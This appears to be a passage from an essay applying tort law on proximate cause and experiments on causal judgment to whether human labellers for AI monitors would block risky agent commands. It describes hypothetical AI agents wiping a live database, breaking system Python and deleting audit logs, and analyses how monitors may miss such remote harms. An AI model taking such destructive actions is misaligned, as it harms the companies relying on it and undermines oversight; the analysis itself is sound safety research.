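The word "foreseeable" is ambiguous. In the narrow sense, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have had it in mind when deciding what to do. In the broad sense, it is foreseeable if a reasonable person who thought of it would not have considered it highly unlikely.

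The trampoline shows the difference. Someone tidying a yard in late summer may not think about storms, but if a neighbour asked whether a strong wind could carry the trampoline onto the road, most people would say it could. According to the findings in the 1961 case, the harbour fire was not foreseeable even in the broad sense. The works manager had considered fire and concluded that it wouldn't happen.

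The same distinction applies to labellers, and it affects how their mistakes could be corrected. A labeller who sees only a command and two buttons will judge by whatever comes to mind. If a harm is foreseeable only in the broad sense, a question such as "what else uses this file?" might change the label. In that case, the mistake comes partly from how the developers collected the data. If the harm would have seemed highly unlikely even to someone who considered it, such a question won't help, and the labeller needs to know more about how the system works.

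### Delay and remoteness

Knobe and Shapiro open their article with *Henningsen v. Markowitz*. In December 1924, Markowitz, a New York shopkeeper, sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old boy, although state law prohibited sales to anyone under 16. The boy's mother tried to return it, but Markowitz refused, so she hid it. About six months later, the boy found it. He and a friend were shooting at a target on a cellar door when a shot went through and blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held Markowitz liable and awarded $23,000.

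Set beside the other cases, it suggests that delay matters very little in itself.

| Case | Time from careless act to harm | Could a reasonable person have foreseen this harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polemis* (plank) | Moments | No | Liable, under a test that the Privy Council later rejected |
| *Palsgraf* (fireworks) | Moments | No | Not liable |
| *The Wagon Mound*, 1961 (oil) | About two and a half days | No, on the evidence in that case | Not liable in negligence |
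| *Thompson* (trampoline) | A few weeks | A jury could find so | Sent to trial |
| *Henningsen* (air rifle) | About six months | Yes, since a child with a rifle may well shoot someone | Liable |

The court found liability in the case with the longest delay, while Palsgraf lost although she was hurt within moments. The table shows that courts can impose liability for a harm that arrives half a year later when the danger was plain from the start. It can't show how often courts ignore delay, because these are famous cases rather than a random sample.

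Andrews counted distance in time as a reason to stop tracing liability because the longer the gap, the more likely it is that other causes have affected the result. On that view, a long gap in which nothing else intervenes should not count for much. An agent creates such a gap when it schedules a command to erase a database six months later.

These cases are an imperfect guide to what people foresee, because the law applies the standard of a reasonable person. "Foreseeable" means that the defendant ought to have foreseen the harm. In the last two rows, Markowitz broke a law meant to keep rifles away from children, and the Iowa couple left the trampoline loose for weeks. A monitor that copied these defendants would have allowed both acts. A court's finding that a harm was foreseeable therefore doesn't show that a typical person would have prevented it. People's actual foresight may stop much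 closer to the act than the legal limit does.

### A limit set by policy

Some limits on legal liability have little to do with foresight. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), the railroad's careless handling of an engine set fire to its own woodshed in Syracuse. The fire spread and destroyed Ryan's house, 130 feet away. New York's highest court refused to make the railroad pay for the house. It held that the loss of the first building was the natural result of the carelessness, but that the spread to other buildings depended on wind, heat and other circumstances outside the railroad's control.

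Nobody living in a nineteenth-century town of wooden buildings could have been surprised that a fire spread. The court also gave more practical reasons. A householder can insure his own house but not the whole neighbourhood, and one accident could ruin almost anyone if people who carelessly started fires had to pay for every building the fire reached.

In *Palsgraf*, Andrews described what had become of this rule. If a railroad's sparks light a man's haystack, and the fire burns his house and his neighbour's, he can recover his losses but the neighbour can't. By then, the rule evidently drew the line between owners rather than between buildings. Andrews said that the railroad had surely caused the neighbour's fire, and that the court was merely expressing its notions of public policy when it said the railroad wasn't the proximate cause. Courts elsewhere drew the line differently.

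An overseer has no reason to think this way. Someone deciding whether a spark-throwing engine could pass a row of wooden houses would count the second house as much as the first, and the third would strengthen the case for stopping the engine. The fire rule is not evidence that people can't foresee harm beyond the first building.

### Fact or verdict

Legal scholars have argued for about a century over how much of proximate cause is like the fire rule. The answer affects what anyone can learn about the minds of overseers from rulings.

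Formalists hold that proximate cause is a fact about the world that judges discover and then use as a reason for imposing liability. Joseph Beale, a Harvard professor, proposed a formalist test in which a court follows the defendant's "active force" only until it comes to rest in a position of apparent safety. The philosopher Michael Moore, a more recent defender of the view, argues that people are more to blame when their wrongdoing causes serious injury, so the law needs to base responsibility on a real causal relation.

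Realists think that judges first decide who ought to pay and then call the result a finding about causes. They can point to *Henningsen*, where the court used Beale's test and held that the shopkeeper's force had not come to rest, although the rifle had lain hidden for months. But Beale had reached the opposite answer in almost the same situation. He thought that if an explosive passes into an adult's hands and a child later gets hold of it, the original wrongdoer is not responsible. The legal scholars William Prosser and W. Page Keeton suggested that "responsible cause" would be a better name for proximate cause. The Restatement (Third) uses "scope of liability" instead.

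Knobe and Shapiro object that realism, taken literally, gives absurd results. Many American states have barred close relatives from suing one another for negligence. In those states, a drunk driver who runs over his wife owes her nothing, but no judge would say that he did not cause her injuries. Realists can reply that judges talk about causation only in hard cases, when they have no simpler reason to give. Knobe and Shapiro answer that judges could always have said that the defendant owed no duty, so it would be odd for them to need causal language for the same purpose. Simester reports a related worry that if "he caused it" only means "he is liable", it can't be a reason for holding him liable.

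English judges tend to say they decide causation by common sense. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, collects many examples, including Lord Wright's remark that courts should understand causation as the man in the street does. Jane Stapleton, a leading critic, calls such appeals "an empty slogan". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took the appeals more seriously and tried to work out the principles ordinary people use, and Summers argues that psychological experiments largely support their account. Knobe and Shapiro propose a middle position, in which people's view of whether an act was wrong affects whether they see it as a cause, which in turn affects whether they hold the actor liable.

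If the formalists are right that judges use the ordinary idea of cause, rulings are good evidence of how overseers will judge distant harms. Judges have months to study the facts, and lawyers on both sides point out what they might miss. A labeller with the same idea of cause and only a few seconds would presumably lose track of the causal chain at the same points, or sooner.

If the realists are right, a ruling mostly shows who the judges thought should bear a loss. Their reasons may include insurance, deterrence or the fear of bankrupting a railroad, none of which a labeller has to consider when deciding whether to block a command. The rulings would still be relevant in one way, because a labeller who thinks "if someone breaks in, that's the burglar's fault" is also judging responsibility, and may well share the judges' sense of what is fair.

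The fire rule fits the realist account but provides almost no evidence about foresight. The harbour case is better evidence, mainly because of what the works manager did before anybody had sued. But no collection of cases can show how often people miss late harms. Nobody sues over a careless act that does no damage, and the parties usually settle when responsibility is obvious, so a disproportionate share of the disputes that reach the higher courts are strange ones.

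### The tests applied to the three actions

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so suppose a human technician had done the three things described earlier: wiped a company's live database, upgraded the operating system's copy of Python, and deleted old audit logs.

All the tests give the same result for the database. The data would have survived but for the command, its loss was immediate, and the risk of losing data is what makes it careless to run such a command without checking. The company and the car rental businesses that depended on its software are obvious victims. But if a traveller found no record of her booking, took a taxi instead and was hurt in a crash, the technician would be a but-for cause of that injury too, and liability would almost certainly not extend to it.

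The Python upgrade passes the but-for test, since the services would otherwise have kept working. The failure is also direct, because a scheduled restart is part of the machine's normal routine rather than an independent cause. A delay of a week or a month before the restart makes no difference. *The Wagon Mound* asks whether a reasonable person should have foreseen that services would fail, and that depends on who the person is. An experienced system administrator knows that an operating system may rely on its own copy of Python. Someone who only wants a project to run probably does not, although a warning that other programs use this copy might be enough to make them stop. A court would judge a professional by professional standards, but an imitation monitor learns only the standards of the people who supplied its labels.

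The log deletion is the hardest of the three. It was a factual cause of the failure to trace the break-in only if the logs would otherwise have been available. If the company kept another copy, or the intruder would have erased the logs anyway, the deletion made no difference.

The technician probably escapes liability under the direct-consequences test, because the intruder looks like one of Scrutton's independent causes, but may be liable under *The Wagon Mound*. Simonds said that it would be wrong to let someone escape liability for "indirect" damage if they could reasonably have foreseen the events in between. Companies keep audit logs largely to investigate problems afterwards, and break-ins are among the main ones.

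Under Section 29, the answer depends on why deleting the logs was wrong in the first place. If it was careless because investigators might one day need them, then a failed investigation is the harm that the rule covers. If the only thing wrong was that the technician had not asked a manager for permission to free up disk space, the failed investigation is more like the broken toe. If a reasonable technician would have seen nothing wrong with the deletion, there was no negligence, whatever happened afterwards. A labeller who sees the same command as only routine tidying will reach that last conclusion and mark it "allowed".

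The intruder's decision to commit a crime complicates this. Simonds judged whatever comes between an act and its harm by whether a person could have foreseen it. Other judges have treated a deliberate crime as a superseding act, which relieves the first person of responsibility, and some have done so even when the crime was not hard to predict.

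## Intervening acts in law and in ordinary judgment

An intervening act comes between a person's act and the harm and helps produce the harm, as the break-in does after the log deletion. Most intervening acts leave the first person responsible. One that relieves them of responsibility is called a superseding act.

The argument against imitation monitors depends on the assumption that people less readily connect an action with a harm when someone else's act comes between them. Judges have had to decide when an intervening act excuses the person who acted first, and psychologists have tested how far ordinary people accept that excuse.

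### Hart and Honoré's two grounds

Hart and Honoré worked out the principles behind common-sense judgments of cause and gave two reasons why a later act might break the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm.

On one view, a later voluntary act breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. Suppose a man throws a lit cigarette into some brambles, and a stranger pours petrol on the smouldering patch before it goes out. The stranger chose to spread the fire, so on this view the stranger, not the smoker, caused the damage. If the wind had spread the fire, the smoker would have caused it. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) describes the legal version of this rule, which requires the later act to be "free, deliberate, and informed".

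The other reason is extreme abnormality. Nobody can predict that an animal will do something bizarre, so bizarre animal behavior breaks the chain of causation much as a freak coincidence would. Hart and Honoré thought the same was true of human conduct so strange that it goes against human nature.

Hart and Honoré used these grounds to explain why courts treat some medical mistakes differently from others. In *Thompson v. Fox* (1937), a careless driver broke a person's hip, and the doctor allegedly treated the fracture so badly that it needed further surgery. The court held that the doctor's carelessness did not supersede the driver's. In *Purchase v. Seelye* (1918), a surgeon confused a railroad worker who had a hernia on his right side with another patient and operated on his left. That mistake did supersede the railroad's negligence. Hart and Honoré argued that the first doctor's act was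 not voluntary in their sense because he didn't intend any harm, and that the surgeon's mistake was abnormal enough to meet the other ground.

Knobe and Shapiro find both explanations forced. The first doctor wasn't sleepwalking or under threat, so he acted freely, if badly. They also repeat Michael Moore's objection that if free choices break causal chains because nothing earlier causes them, careless free choices should too. The surgeon mixed up two patients, which is a stupid mistake, but a common human one. The obvious difference between the two cases is that the surgeon's conduct was worse. Hart and Honoré couldn't say so, because they wanted an account of causation that made no moral judgments.

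### What usually supersedes

Courts are fairly consistent in holding a careless person liable even when someone else's ordinary carelessness later contributes to the harm. In *Matthews v. Porter* (1962), Grover Porter caused a collision, and Jacqueline Matthews stopped to help his injured wife. Another driver's carelessness further up the highway then sent two cars sliding towards them, and one crushed Matthews, but Porter remained liable.

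Rescues count as superseding causes even less often, and only when they are utterly foolhardy. A person who creates a danger is usually liable for injuries to anyone who tries to help, and for injuries that a clumsy rescuer causes. Some courts have even awarded compensation to a person who tried to rescue someone who was saving property.

The law treats later deliberate wrongs differently. If a careless driver puts someone in hospital and a nurse attacks the patient for being rude, the driver is not liable for the attack.

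Prosser and Keeton, whose textbook collects many of these cases, try to explain them all by foreseeability. Doctors sometimes make mistakes, so a driver who injures someone should expect them, but nobody expects a nurse to assault a patient. The explanation fails when the harm is predictable but the route to it is not. If the owner of an oil tank carelessly leaves residue inside and lightning makes it explode, the owner is liable, although nobody could have foreseen the lightning. But if someone carelessly digs a dangerous hole in a pavement and a third person deliberately pushes a pedestrian into it, the digger usually escapes liability, although anyone could have predicted that someone would fall in.

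Prosser and Keeton suggest that a careless person may be entitled to disregard someone else's deliberate wrong, even if they foresaw it. A labeller who discounts an intruder's crime reasons the same way.

In the cases that Prosser and Keeton describe, a suicide committed in a state of insanity does not supersede the original wrong, because courts treat it as a direct result of the original injury. A suicide by someone in full command of their faculties usually does supersede the original wrong if that wrong was merely careless. If the wrong was intentional, as in blackmail or torture, courts have allowed recovery.

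The air rifle case, *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, involves more people than any of these. After Markowitz sold the rifle illegally and before the injury, the mother hid it, the boy found it and took turns shooting it with a friend, and a seven-year-old was playing behind the cellar door. The court held that none of their acts relieved Markowitz of liability, because in its view they had only released a danger that he created.

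Other courts have decided similar cases differently, depending on what the parents knew. If the parents never learned that their child had something dangerous, the seller is liable in every case that Prosser and Keeton cite. If they knew and still failed to keep it away from the child, some courts have held that the seller is not liable.

### A model based on abnormality

Knobe and Shapiro propose a simpler rule for harms that need both acts, in which the later act supersedes the earlier one if it is more abnormal. An act can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a norm, including a moral one.

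Whether the original wrongdoer remains liable depends mostly on whether the later act was worse than the original wrong. A careless driver remains liable when a doctor treats the victim carelessly, because the doctor's conduct is no worse than the driver's. A nurse who harms the victim out of revenge does something much worse, so the driver is not liable for that harm. A rescuer is doing something admirable, so the rescue has to be very reckless before it looks worse than the original wrong. In the air rifle case, the mother hid the rifle badly, but that was no worse than selling it to a child.

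The oil tank case is harder to explain, because a lightning strike on a particular tank is far rarer than a careless owner, yet it isn't a superseding cause. Knobe and Shapiro consider only moral abnormality here, and lightning isn't morally abnormal, so their model gives the right answer. They don't provide a general rule for when rarity counts.

They explain why abnormality matters with a mathematical model by Thomas Icard and colleagues. To decide whether an act caused a harm, people imagine ways things might have gone, mostly normal ones. They ask whether the harm would still have occurred when they imagine the act not happening, and whether it would still have followed under slightly different circumstances when they imagine the act happening.

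Let *c* be the normality of the earlier act and *a* the normality of the later one, each between 0 and 1. If the harm needs both acts, removing the earlier act always prevents it, and keeping the earlier act leads to harm only when the later one also happens. The causal strength of the earlier act is therefore

(1 − c) × 1 + c × a.

Swapping a and c gives the strength of the later act, (1 − a) + a × c. Subtracting the earlier act's strength from this leaves c − a, so people will see the later act as the bigger cause exactly when it is less normal than the earlier one.

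Suppose the harm is that someone needs the deleted logs and can't get them. The numbers below are invented, with 0.9 for a normal act and 0.1 for an abnormal one.

| Earlier act | Later act | Strength of earlier act | Strength of later act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine deletion (0.9) | An auditor asks for the logs (0.9) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Routine deletion (0.9) | An intruder breaks in (0.1) | 0.19 | 0.99 |
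| Deletion that breaks a rule (0.1) | An intruder breaks in (0.1) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same files disappear in every row. But when the later act is a crime, the causal strength of a routine deletion falls from 0.91 to 0.19, because people mostly imagine a world in which nobody breaks in and the deletion does no harm. If a rule forbids the deletion, its causal strength returns to 0.91.

An overseer who rarely imagines break-ins would have the same trouble before the event. Knobe and Shapiro defend this habit as sensible. They argue that the worse a possible wrong is, the less other people should have to plan for it. For example, a driver has to allow for the car in front braking suddenly, but doesn't have to bulletproof their own car in case someone opens fire. This rule may be fair to drivers, but it is poor advice for anyone deciding whether to keep security records.

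When either act alone would have been enough to cause the outcome, the model predicts, more surprisingly, that people will see a forbidden act as less of a cause than an allowed one. Experiments have confirmed this. In one scenario, a boss tells Suzy to come in at nine and forbids Billy to come in at all. Both arrive at nine and set off a motion detector, which needs only one person to trigger it. People rate Billy as less of a cause when he was forbidden to come than when he was allowed to. If people simply exaggerated the causal role of anyone they wanted to blame, they would rate him as more of a cause when he was forbidden.

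### Cases that the model fits badly

In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train conductor forgot to stop at a station and let an 18-year-old passenger off half a mile away at night. Two men raped her as she walked back along the tracks. Their crimes were far worse than the conductor's mistake, so under the model they should supersede it. Virginia's highest court still held the railroad liable, because its negligence consisted of exposing her to such a crime. Courts have similarly held liable a hotel that left a safe unlocked and a contractor who did not maintain barricades after someone wrongfully removed them.

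Knobe and Shapiro deal with these cases by adding an exception for protective duties, which exist because other people may do wrong. Someone whose job is to lock a safe inevitably thinks about thieves, so a theft doesn't seem like a remote possibility. They admit that no study had tested this when they wrote.

Courts treat some harmless-looking events as superseding causes even when the model predicts they shouldn't. In *Goneau v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Saint Marie Railway Co.* (1922), a brakeman fell while repairing a faulty coupling between two railway cars. His fall was less abnormal than the railroad's negligence, but the court did not hold the railroad liable. Courts have also cleared speeding drivers who hit children running into the road, because the speeding only brought the car to that place at that moment. Knobe and Shapiro attribute these results to policy, because otherwise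 a careless person would have to insure everyone against any accident that happened to follow.

Their model still explains the hospital and rescue cases better than foreseeability alone. But a model is hard to refute when any failure can be attributed to policy. They took their cases from Prosser and Keeton's textbook, which reduces the risk that they picked convenient ones. However, they rated how abnormal each act was themselves, knowing how the court had ruled, and other readers might rank some of the acts differently.

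### Experiments on order and rule-breaking

Experiments can change one feature of a story at a time, which courts can't do. In one of the four studies in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 students read about John, who was speeding when he hit another car, and named the primary cause of the accident. Of the 58 students who read each version, 47 named John when spilled oil had also contributed, 40 when a branch hid a stop sign, and only 25 when the other driver had ignored the stop sign.

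So another person's carelessness displaced John as the cause much more than a physical obstacle did. But the careless driver was also the person hurt, and people may judge a careless victim more harshly than they would a careless stranger.

John's reason for speeding also mattered, even though it made no difference to how the cars collided. When he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, 43 of 87 students named him as the primary cause, compared with 69 of 87 when he was hurrying to hide cocaine.

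Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, separated the effect of order from the effect of breaking a rule. In their scenario, Alice and Zoe work for the same company. If two people are logged in to its central computer at once, the computer automatically sends an empty email, deletes dangerous spam or deletes important customer emails, depending on the version. Nobody knows that this will happen. The 1,283 participants each read one of 18 versions and answered a single question about who caused the result, choosing Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

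This is quite close to the log case. Neither woman's login causes the other's, and the result needs both.

When the only result was an empty email and the two logged in at the same time, 81.5% of people chose both. When one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5% chose both, and 43.9% chose the later person alone. The two had done the same thing, so recency alone made many people overlook the earlier act.

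In other versions, a company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone, and Zoe broke it. When the two logged in at the same time, 74 of 92 people named Zoe as the only cause of the empty email. When Zoe logged in first and Alice followed, 62.7% still named Zoe alone and 14.7% named Alice alone. The broken rule affected people's answers much more than the login order did, even though the rule had nothing to do with email.

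The versions with a bad result are more worrying for oversight. When the two women logged in at the same time, nobody had broken a rule, and the computer deleted customer emails, 43.2% of people said that neither woman had caused it, compared with 11.1% for the empty email. The share was still 37.3% when Zoe logged in after Alice. Many people seem reluctant to name anyone as the cause of a bad result that came from two permitted acts, and the same reluctance would make them less likely to identify a dangerous routine command as a cause of harm.

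Reuter and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people tended to pick the first event as the cause, rather than the most recent, when each event in a chain caused the next, like falling dominoes. If an agent's command sets off forty automatic scripts, people looking back may well blame that command.

*Causal Superseding* (2015), by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, reports that a wrongful act can also make people see an innocent act as less of a cause. In the experiment, as Knobe and Shapiro describe it, Sue plans to buy the left half of a pair of bookends. Her husband, Bill, either buys the right half from a friend or steals it, and Sue then buys the left half. People see Sue as less of a cause of the couple's having the pair when Bill stole his half.

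Bill acted before Sue, so recency can't explain the result. A wish to excuse her can't explain it either, since owning two bookends isn't a harm. People seem to give other contributing factors less causal credit when someone has done wrong, whether those factors came before or after the wrongdoing.

### Experiments on length and intention

Alicke tested longer chains in another study, in which 112 students each read one of four stories about a person whose act led to six or seven misfortunes, one after another. The person had either a good or a bad motive, and the students rated from 0 to 10 how far the person had caused each misfortune.

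In one story, somebody tells Hilary about some jewellery. Hilary gets a job at the house and tries to steal the jewellery, and the owner falls down the stairs and ends up with a permanent limp. Students rated the causal role of the person who mentioned the jewellery in the attempted theft at about 3 if that person had a good motive and over 7 if the motive was bad. For the limp, the ratings were below 1 and just under 3, respectively. Ratings generally fell as the harms became more remote, but at every step they were higher when the motive was bad.

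Students therefore saw the first person as having almost no causal role when that person's motive was good and the harm was remote. Most dangerous actions by AI agents will presumably fit this pattern, since an agent tidying up a disk, for example, has no apparent motive except to be helpful.

Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, studied cases in which the first act is plainly criminal. In their stories, loosely based on a murder case, Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, Ben does so, and she dies. Ninety people rated each man's causal responsibility from 0 to 100. Ben's average rating was 89.9 and Adam's was 75.0. Ben was also rated higher on blame and deserved punishment, though the gaps were smaller.

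Ninety-nine people took part in a second study. In the version given to some of them, Veronica survived the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later died when the injury made her fall down a flight of stairs. Adding this step lowered the ratings of both men's causal responsibility, though the effect was barely statistically significant. It also lowered the punishment people thought the men deserved, but had no significant effect on blame. Even with this step, the average ratings all stayed above 75.

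That study can't show that length alone was responsible, because people also thought that Adam and Ben were less able to foresee a death on the stairs than a death from the attack. In real cases, harms at the end of longer chains are usually harder to foresee, but a longer chain whose end was just as predictable might not have lowered the ratings at all. Cheung and colleagues cite Engelmann and Waldmann (2022) as finding that people consider an action more permissible when the chain from it to the harm is longer, and that foreseeability also affects their judgments.

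The third study, with 136 people, varied what each man intended. Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to rough her up, and Ben killed her either deliberately or by accident. When Adam had wanted her dead, people rated the two men about equally responsible, at 88.9 for Adam and 91.8 for Ben. When Adam had only wanted her roughed up, his rating was 80.3 and Ben's was 95.4.

Ben's intention made no significant difference to how people compared the two men. This is a problem for both legal theories, which imply that Adam's share should fall further when Ben kills on purpose. If Ben decides on his own to kill someone whom Adam wanted him only to hurt, Hart and Honoré would call that a free and deliberate act that breaks the causal chain, and Knobe and Shapiro would call it more abnormal than an accidental killing. The attack may already have been so wrong in every version that a worse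 motive could hardly add anything, and many of the ratings were close to the maximum.

Intention had a modest effect in Alicke's work too. He asked 382 students about a man whose business partner died after eating poisoned food. The students compared the poisoning with other possible causes, such as the partner's liver disease. The poisoning scored 2.75 if it was deliberate and 1.94 if it was accidental. Whether the partner would have died without the poison mattered far more. The poisoning scored 4.98 if he would have lived without it and −0.95 if he would have died anyway.

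Together, these experiments support the third premise for some actions but not others. An extra step or a later person's act weakens people's sense that the first act caused the harm. The effect is small when the first act was already wrong and large when it looked innocent, which is also when a labeller has no other reason to block it. Participants knew the outcome, so the experiments tested how people explain harm after it happens, not how they decide beforehand whether to allow an action.

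### Suits against AI companies

Courts are now dealing with intervening acts in suits against AI companies. Families and victims have sued over suicides, killings and threats in which a chatbot allegedly played a part. In each case, a person's own decision came between the chatbot's output and the harm. The early rulings mostly decide whether the suits can go ahead.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the wrongful death suit to proceed (AP, 2025) and rejected, for now, the argument that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output. The judge found that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk, because releasing the app "created a foreseeable risk of harm" (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI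 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so this judge did not find that the chatbot caused the death. Even if the company owed a duty of care, a court would still have to decide whether the suicide superseded the company's negligence. If the duty was to guard against self-harm, a court could treat suicide as the risk that made the company's conduct negligent, as the Virginia court treated the crimes against the railway passenger. The older rule for careless wrongs would favour the company if the person was in full command of their faculties. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so courts in other cases will have to choose between the two approaches.

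In one of these cases, which involves violence against someone else, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a mentally unwell man's delusions before a murder-suicide. In April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, a federal judge refused to pause the case while a similar one continued in state court, because the state case might not settle everything. That ruling was about court procedure, not causation.

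In the same month, a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked. His former girlfriend feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was temporary, and OpenAI had suspended the account before she sued. Still, the judge restricted access because of a crime that someone other than OpenAI might commit later. Whether OpenAI would have been liable for that crime is a separate question.

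More court decisions are likely. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counts about two dozen suits in California in July and reports that lawyers expect at least 50. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence claims will likely be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

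### The intruder and the deleted logs

Whether the intruder's crime displaces the deletion depends mostly on why the company kept the logs.

Suppose a technician's manager has told her to keep the audit logs for a year so that the company can investigate break-ins. She deletes them after three months to save space. Under Hart and Honoré's rule about voluntary acts, the intruder would still be the cause. But her duty existed because of intruders, so a court would probably treat her like the hotel that left its safe unlocked. Ordinary people would probably agree, since she broke a rule, and Reuter and colleagues found that even an irrelevant rule strongly affects whom people pick as the cause.

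Now suppose that nobody has mentioned break-ins, and her only instruction is to free up disk space. The deletion looks normal, and the intruder later commits a serious crime. Both legal theories support holding the intruder alone responsible, and the experiments suggest that most people would do so too, although the company loses the same evidence in both versions.

A labeller looking at the agent's command may not know which situation they are in, because the command is the same in both and the policy may be in a document they have never read. They may well allow the command in both situations.

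A rule displayed beside the command could change this. The written rule in Anthropic's classifier against disabling logging has a similar effect, because it makes the deletion itself a violation, so nobody has to predict a crime. Such rules help only with dangers that somebody has already thought to address.

Another person's crime does not always stop labellers from blocking an action. An agent that posts a password on a public page also does no harm until a thief uses it, but everyone knows that passwords exist to keep thieves out, so most labellers would think of the thief at once and block the post. The Python upgrade can go wrong without anyone else acting, so a labeller who allows it can't be shifting responsibility onto another person.

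## Blaming an action afterwards and forbidding it beforehand

The judges in these cases knew that somebody had come to harm, and most people in the experiments knew the outcome. An overseer has to decide whether to forbid an action before any harm has happened. How people assign blame is good evidence of what they would forbid only if they connect actions with harms in much the same way when looking ahead as when looking back.

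Foreseeing a harm is in one respect harder than tracing its cause. After a harm, investigators have a single chain of past events to follow. If they can't trace a break-in, they will ask where the logs went and soon find the command that deleted them. A reviewer judging that command before it runs faces a huge number of possible futures, nearly all of them harmless, with nothing to mark the one in which the missing logs make a break-in untraceable.

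Forbidding an action beforehand may be easier in another respect. After a break-in, the intruder is the obvious person to blame, and a court may treat the crime as a superseding act. Beforehand, there is no intruder to draw the overseer's attention away from the command. An overseer who does think of intruders can keep the logs without deciding whose fault a break-in would be.

### Causes of an event that has not happened yet

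Most research on how people choose between causes uses past events, but Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) asked about a future one in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*.

In their first experiment, 275 people watched short videos of two balls colliding. One ball then moved towards a goal, past a forked tube and a paddle that could change its path. Before each video, the researchers announced an arbitrary rule about either the balls or the paddle, such as "the balls are not supposed to collide". Every video stopped before the ball reached the goal. Participants said what "will cause the ball to reach the goal", choosing from the collision, what the paddle did or failed to do, the shape of the tube and some other event.

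People tended to choose whichever event had broken the rule as the cause. Breaking the rule multiplied an event's odds of being chosen by about 14 in one video, 9 in another and a little under 3 in the third. In the third video, most people chose the paddle's movement even when the rule forbade the collision. The paddle had moved after the balls collided, so the researchers suspected that people were also favouring the latest event.

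They tested this in their third experiment by changing the order, so that the paddle moved first in some videos. The 365 participants again favoured the event that broke the rule, and also favoured whichever event came later. Both tendencies had appeared in the earlier study of two employees logging in to a computer, where people knew the result.

A fourth experiment, with 211 people, had no announced rule. Half first watched five videos in which the balls never collided, and the other half watched five in which the paddle always moved to block the tube. In the final video, the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. People tended to choose as the cause whichever of these was unusual given the videos they had already seen. For some participants, the researchers put smiley faces on the balls and explained that people were controlling them. This made the collision look more deliberate but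 had no significant effect on which cause people chose.

People favour abnormal and recent events as causes even when they don't know the outcome and have nobody to blame. Henne and colleagues think this happens because norms affect which alternatives people imagine, and people imagine alternatives when they think about the future as well as the past. If that is right, overseers will have the same habit and will seldom imagine what would happen without a permitted, routine command.

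The experiment still differs greatly from deciding whether to veto an action. Participants knew from the question that the ball would reach the goal, and they only had to explain why. An overseer can see the action but doesn't know whether it will cause harm. Nobody in the study decided whether to stop anything, and a ball entering a goal is not a harm.

Choosing a cause is also a different task from finding a way to prevent something. A person can name the collision as the cause and still know that the paddle could have stopped the ball. An overseer can prevent a harm by removing any necessary cause, even if it isn't the main one. The preference for recent events could help, because the agent's command is the latest event at the moment of a veto. That preference would work against a veto only if the overseer had already imagined the break-in that might follow.

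### The same decision before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) made a more direct comparison in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, putting the same decision about a precaution to people before and after a disaster. They based the scenario on an American flood case, *Petition of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1964). The 76 participants, all Stanford students, each watched slides and listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony.

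In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. No boats pass in those months, so the bridge doesn't need an operator for traffic. But ice, debris or a loose boat could jam under the bridge and dam the river, and an operator on duty could prevent a flood by raising the bridge.

One group of 25 acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to pay for a winter operator. Another group of 26 heard matching evidence as jurors. They learned that the city had decided against an operator, and that in the first winter a barge had lodged under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The bakery's owner was now suing. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. The last group, also of 25, heard the same trial but were also warned about hindsight and told to think of other ways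 events could have turned out.

All three groups used the same arithmetic. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) wanted to hire one. Among the jurors, 15 of the 26 who had not heard the warning (57.7%) and 14 of the 25 who had (56.0%) thought the city should have done so, for a total of 29 out of 51 (56.9%). With groups this small, the true gap between committee members and jurors could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 55 percentage points, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

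Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it was and how easily anyone could have foreseen it. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier studies, neither warnings nor rewards for unbiased answers had reduced the bias. Some researchers had reduced it by making people write down reasons why things might have gone differently, but the jurors in this experiment did not have to do that.

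People who veto actions before the outcomes are known are in the committee's position. Suppose a developer labels each action by majority vote. Given the evidence about the bridge, 19 of 25 committee members would let the city go without an operator, so the label would be "allowed". Most jurors would give the opposite label on nearly the same evidence. A monitor trained on the committee's votes would learn to allow the city to leave the bridge unattended.

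The committee members considered the harm and judged it too unlikely. An engineer had described the flood to them, one official had argued for the operator, and they had a formula and plenty of time. A labeller who sees a command and two buttons gets none of this help, and so may never get as far as estimating a probability.

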